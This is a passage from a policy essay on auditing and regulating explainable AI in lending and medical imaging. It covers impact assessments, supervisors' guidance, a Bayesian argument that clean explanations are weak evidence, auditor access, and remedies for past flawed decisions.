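Rudin's weaker rule fits this evidence best. Under it, a lender that wants to use a complex model would have to show what the model gains over a scorecard, and a supervisor could reject the model if the gain is too small to justify the extra work of checking it.

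### Adding an impact assessment and a justification

In *Bridging the gap between AI and explainability in the GDPR*, Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues (2022) studied credit scoring and the diagnosis of COVID-19 from medical images. They argue that current models can't provide a clear causal link between inputs and decisions, so their explanations may not be good enough to count as a safeguard under the GDPR. On a strict reading, regulators would then have to ban such models or tolerate a breach of the law.

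They propose that an organisation should add other evidence when the best available explanation is inadequate, because the GDPR treats explanation as one of several safeguards, alongside human review, the right to contest a decision, and auditing.

Part of this evidence would come from a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The organisation describes the system, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, analyses the risks and asks for the views of the people affected. Hamon and colleagues would like the organisation to publish at least parts of the assessment. They would add a justification covering the model's performance, robustness and fairness as well as its explanations.

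A lender would check, for example, whether its model disadvantages a social group or exploits people with gambling problems by charging them interest they can't afford. A hospital would check whether its model misses infections and raises false alarms more often for minorities. If the model were especially error-prone on some kinds of case, a person would review them. Neither organisation would need to know how its model works internally to do this.

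Supervisors can check an organisation's assessment of its own model more easily than its explanations, although the organisation has the same conflict of interest in both. They can test a statement such as "approval rates differ by less than 5 points" by running the model. It is much harder to show that the organisation should have chosen one defensible explanation over another.

Hamon and colleagues suggest that high performance might justify less legible results, with medical imaging in mind, where better performance could save lives. This suggestion needs more caution, because networks performed well on COVID-19 images by recognising side markers. Measured performance is a good justification only if it holds up at new hospitals and after testers have edited the images. Hamon and colleagues also assume that a robust model will have more trustworthy explanations, but there is little evidence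 of this for the tabular data that lenders use.

A justification of the whole system also can't replace the reasons that the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment requires for an individual decision. The proposal therefore works as a supplement to individual explanations.

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) argues that companies should have to justify such systems before using them, and that regulation has relied too heavily on reacting afterwards. A licensing authority would need the staff and access to test models itself, or it would have to base its decisions on the companies' own paperwork.

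### What financial and cybersecurity authorities advise

In *Managing explanations*, a Financial Stability Institute paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) argue that financial supervisors may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that firms assess the risks properly and manage them. Under existing guidelines, complex models count as riskier and must meet stricter requirements, including for explainability, although they are the hardest to explain.

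Some of the proposed safeguards don't depend on explanations. If a bank uses a complex model to calculate how much capital it must hold, the supervisor could restrict the model to certain kinds of risk or set an output floor, a minimum capital requirement that applies even if the model calculates a lower one. A floor limits the damage even if nobody understands the model's error. There is no exact equivalent for refused loan applicants, though a lender could have a person decide all cases close to the approval threshold.

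Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn supervisors about the limits of post hoc explanations, including the lack of an accepted measure of whether they are correct. They also summarise advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that supervisors could let insurers use complex models provided they also use tools such as SHAP or LIME, while recognising the limits of these tools. If the risks are high or the tools inadequate, insurers could consider simpler models. A system that is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

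The condition about tools is weak on its own, because any insurer can install SHAP, and it will produce numbers whether the model is good or bad. The advice to consider simpler models is more useful.

BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, wrote its sceptical 2025 paper on explanations partly to alert the experts on committees working out how to apply the AI Act. Its separate July 2025 paper on bias sets out steps that developers and organisations should take to detect, prevent and reduce bias throughout a system's life, according to CADE's *Germany’s cybersecurity agency warns of hidden dangers in biased AI systems*. A supervisor who followed both papers would look for bias in the data and the decisions, and would not treat an explanation as proof that there is none.

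### Matching the method to the duty

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), who worked on a model for intensive care units, take a more favourable view in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*. When a unit is full, a coordinator has to decide which patients can move to another ward. The model predicts how much longer each patient will need intensive care, and an explanation shows the five most important inputs over the previous hours.

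Hummel and colleagues first considered who needs the explanation and why. The coordinator has to judge a prediction about one patient, so the method must explain single predictions. The developers regularly retrain the network and may change its structure, so the method must also work with any model. Hummel and colleagues recommend using tests of faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity to help choose among the methods that qualify, such as SHAP and LIME.

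They don't claim that an explanation is enough. It can show how the model arrived at a prediction but not whether the prediction is right, and compliance also requires risk management, standards and legal assessment. They warn developers not to "XAI-wash" an unsuitable system by using explanations to make it look acceptable.

Sovrano and colleagues apply the same principle to the AI Act's separate duties. For example, they exclude LIME and DiCE from the technical documentation because these methods explain single decisions, while the documentation must describe the whole model. They suggest keeping detailed SHAP results in the technical file and summarizing them as simple rules for other readers. Since a summary can introduce its own errors, the company would have to validate the version people read.

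This approach answers part of the objection from Bordt and colleagues, because a method chosen for a stated purpose leaves the company less freedom. But there is little evidence that it works. Hummel and colleagues report no results from the tests they recommend, and their system was still under development. Sovrano and colleagues found that their ranking of methods hardly depended on how much weight they gave each legal requirement, but they didn't vary their ratings of the methods themselves, which are more open to dispute.

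Who does the validation also matters. Hummel and colleagues note that a developer assessing its own system under the AI Act partly takes on the role of the regulator. A company that chooses the explanation method and is the only one to test it still has a conflict of interest.

### Why a clean explanation is weak evidence

Suppose that 30% of the models a supervisor reviews are flawed. Call an explanation clean if it shows nothing suspicious. In this invented example, 90% of flawed models and 95% of sound ones produce clean explanations. The probability that a model with a clean explanation is flawed is

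$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.95}\approx0.29$$

The clean explanation has lowered the risk by about one percentage point. Now suppose that the supervisor tests the model's decisions directly, and that 10% of flawed models and 95% of sound ones pass. The risk for a model that passes is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.1}{0.3\times0.1+0.7\times0.95}\approx0.04$$

For 1,000 models, the possible results are:

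| Result | Flawed models | Sound models | Risk that the model is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean explanation | 270 | 665 | 29% |
| Suspicious explanation | 30 | 35 | 46% |
| Passes the direct test | 30 | 665 | 4% |
| Fails the direct test | 270 | 35 | 89% |

Sound models pass both checks equally often, so the difference between the checks comes entirely from how often flawed models pass. A clean explanation is weak evidence that a model is sound, because flawed models produce clean explanations almost as often as sound ones do.

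Suspicious explanations are more informative, since they raise the estimated risk from 30% to 46%. A supervisor should therefore follow up on an explanation that reveals a problem but give little credit for one that doesn't.

Collecting more explanations from the same model and method helps less than collecting independent evidence, because the method can miss the same flaw each time. A method that can't represent blur, for example, will miss it in every image. Ten clean explanations would lower the risk to 20% only if they were independent.

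The direct test is strong evidence only against the flaws it is designed to detect. The medical model that relies on the patient's position is an example. If 80% of models with this kind of flaw pass a test at a new hospital, passing reduces the risk only to 27%, hardly lower than after a clean explanation.

### An order of review

A busy supervisor might look at explanations first and directly test only the models that seem suspicious. With the numbers above, 65 of the 1,000 models would get the direct test. If the two checks miss flaws independently, the test would catch 27 flawed models and the supervisor would approve the other 273. If the supervisor tested every model directly, only 30 flawed models would be approved.

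A direct test costs more than a review of explanations. But such reviews find so few flawed models that testing every model directly is cheaper per flawed model found, unless a direct test costs more than about 29 times as much as a review.

If the supervisor always did both checks on every model, their order would make no difference to the final probability. It matters when a review can stop early. It also matters because earlier results affect how a supervisor should interpret later ones. As Günther and colleagues showed, some attributions become informative once the reader has a guarantee about the model's behaviour. This suggests the following order:

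1. **Test the model's decisions.** Look for small changes that flip them, try the model on data from new places, and compare approval and error rates between groups. Change a protected trait and nothing else, especially for people near the threshold.
2. **Validate the explanation method.** Train copies of the model with known flaws and count how often the explanations reveal them. Check whether changing the inputs that an explanation names really changes the output, and whether explanations are equally accurate for all groups. The AXE test can help here.
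3. **Read individual explanations.** Use them to answer complaints and to look for problems that the tests didn't cover.

Validation replaces the assumed 90% with a measured figure. If the explanations revealed 60% of the known flaws, only 40% of flawed models would produce clean explanations, and a clean one would lower the risk of a flaw from 30% to 15%. The real risk would probably be higher, because flaws a tester can plant are often easier to see than those developers overlook.

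The order works reasonably well on the cases in earlier sections. Comparing approval rates exposes the postcode lender, and changing the group of applicants near the threshold exposes the lender that discriminates only among middle-income applicants. For the linear model with 1,000 weights, the tester has to search deliberately for the most harmful change.

The COVID-19 networks show where a strict sequence would fail. Testing them at new hospitals revealed a problem, and the maps helped researchers identify it. Anything suspicious in an individual explanation should therefore lead to a new direct test.

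A bank owes a refused applicant reasons whether or not a supervisor has reviewed its model. The order therefore determines how much weight a supervisor gives to each kind of evidence and doesn't affect when the bank sends its letters.

### The access that auditors need

How much of this an examiner can do depends on what the company makes available. Bordt and colleagues consider several levels of access:

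| Access | What an examiner can check | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and letters collected from applicants | Group outcomes among those who took part | Any case that nobody submitted |
| Running the model and the explanation method | Group outcomes on the examiner's own data, small input changes, whether explanations match decisions | Whether the company answers with the model it really uses |
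| Code, settings and training data as well | Whether the company set up the explanation method sensibly, and what happens when the model is retrained | Showing that one defensible design choice was wrong |

Most direct tests require only suitable data and the ability to run the model. Training copies of the model with known flaws also requires the code and training data. If the company trains these copies itself, the examiner should be able to repeat a sample of the work.

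In the middle row, the company may run the model in private and send back the answers, which would let it substitute a less flawed model during the audit. An examiner can guard against this by resubmitting old applications from the bank's logs and comparing the answers with the original decisions. Running a sealed copy of the model on the examiner's own computers would be safer still.

Companies will object that access exposes trade secrets. Hamon and colleagues add that full transparency can make a model easier to attack and reveal ways to defeat its explanation method. These are good reasons not to publish the code, but a company can still show it to a supervisor in confidence.

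A bank can't give regulators access to an AI model if it doesn't have that access itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey in which half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from other companies. Financial authorities differ in how they treat this problem. American guidance lets banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and on comparisons with other models. Japan's allows validation with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for purpose if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it.

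The Emirati rule gives vendors the strongest reason to cooperate, but read literally, it could exclude every large language model. The American approach fits the order of review better because sensitivity analysis is a direct test. However, the bank still cannot examine the training data, so supervisors also need access to the vendor.

Access also helps regulators little unless they have staff who can use it. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner with limited resources could fully check a system built by a large team, even with all the code. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues urge regulators to invest in training their staff.

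### Fixing the method in advance

A company has less room to choose a convenient explanation if it commits to a method before it makes any decisions. The experiments by Bordt and colleagues indicate that the commitment should cover the method, its settings and the baseline. It should also set a rule for choosing among counterfactuals and fix the random seeds, as Hinns and colleagues recommend.

Committing to a method makes its explanations easier to manipulate. LIME and SHAP often run the model on combinations of inputs that no applicant would submit. A company that knows which method the supervisor will use can change how its model treats these combinations, which changes the explanations but not the real decisions. The method for applicants' letters should still be fixed and known, but supervisors should keep some of their own tests and test data secret.

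The commitment also has to apply after the model is updated. The developers of the intensive care model retrain it as new data arrive, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that existing guidelines don't make clear what counts as a change to an AI model. The cautious approach is to repeat at least the main direct tests and a short validation of the explanation method on every new version before anyone uses it to make decisions about people.

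### Costs for small providers

Running a model thousands of times is cheap. For a small lender, the harder part is having enough data. Suppose that it receives 500 applications a year, 50 of them from a minority group, and approves about half. The margin of error for the gap in approval rates is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{50}+\frac{0.25}{450}}\approx0.15$$

so the lender can't reliably distinguish a fair model from one with a gap of 10 points. If 20 such lenders use the same model and pool their results, the margin falls to about 3 points.

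This is a reason to test a vendor's model once for all its customers, or to have supervisors maintain shared test data. A small lender can also change only the protected trait in its existing applications and see whether the model's output changes. This test works with few cases but doesn't detect proxies for the trait.

Exempting small lenders would be a poor solution, because a wrongful refusal does the same harm whatever the lender's size. Supervisors could instead require less work for simpler models. With a linear scorecard, anyone can calculate the reasons for a refusal from the weights, so the explanation method needs little validation. Small lenders would then have a reason to choose the kind of model Rudin recommends, though they would still have to compare outcomes between groups.

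### Past decisions and explanations

The AI Act's duties to correct a flawed system or stop using it don't require a bank to reconsider the people it has already refused.

A sensible first step is to run the corrected model on the old applications. Suppose a lender refused 10,000 people while the flaw was present. The corrected model would approve 300 of them and still refuse another 1,200, but for different main reasons. The lender should offer the 300 a new decision. It should also write to the 1,200 with the corrected reasons, because some may be paying off a debt that had nothing to do with the refusal. People who got a loan only because of the flaw should normally keep it, since they relied on the lender's decision.

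The corrected model can't settle every case. The lender never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a model trained on its records may repeat part of the old mistake. A person should therefore review refusals in the group that the flaw harmed, at least for applicants who scored near the threshold.

In a hospital, urgency matters more than the number of changed results. If a model missed disease in one group of patients, doctors should first recheck scans from patients whose condition may still be treatable. Patients who had unnecessary treatment also need to know, but for most of them a short delay does less harm.

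Sometimes the model is sound and only the explanation method is faulty. The decisions can then stand, but the letters explaining them gave wrong reasons, which may have led applicants not to complain. Applicants should receive corrected reasons and a new chance to contest the decision.

A company shouldn't delete or overwrite the old explanations. They show what it told people at the time, and an applicant may need her letter as evidence in court. To reproduce an explanation, the company has to keep the model version, baseline, settings and random seed along with the application. The AI Act's general minimum for keeping logs is six months, which is too short for loans whose problems may take years to appear. Keeping everything indefinitely would conflict with the GDPR's limits on storing personal data, so regulators should set a period that at least covers the time people have to bring a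 claim.
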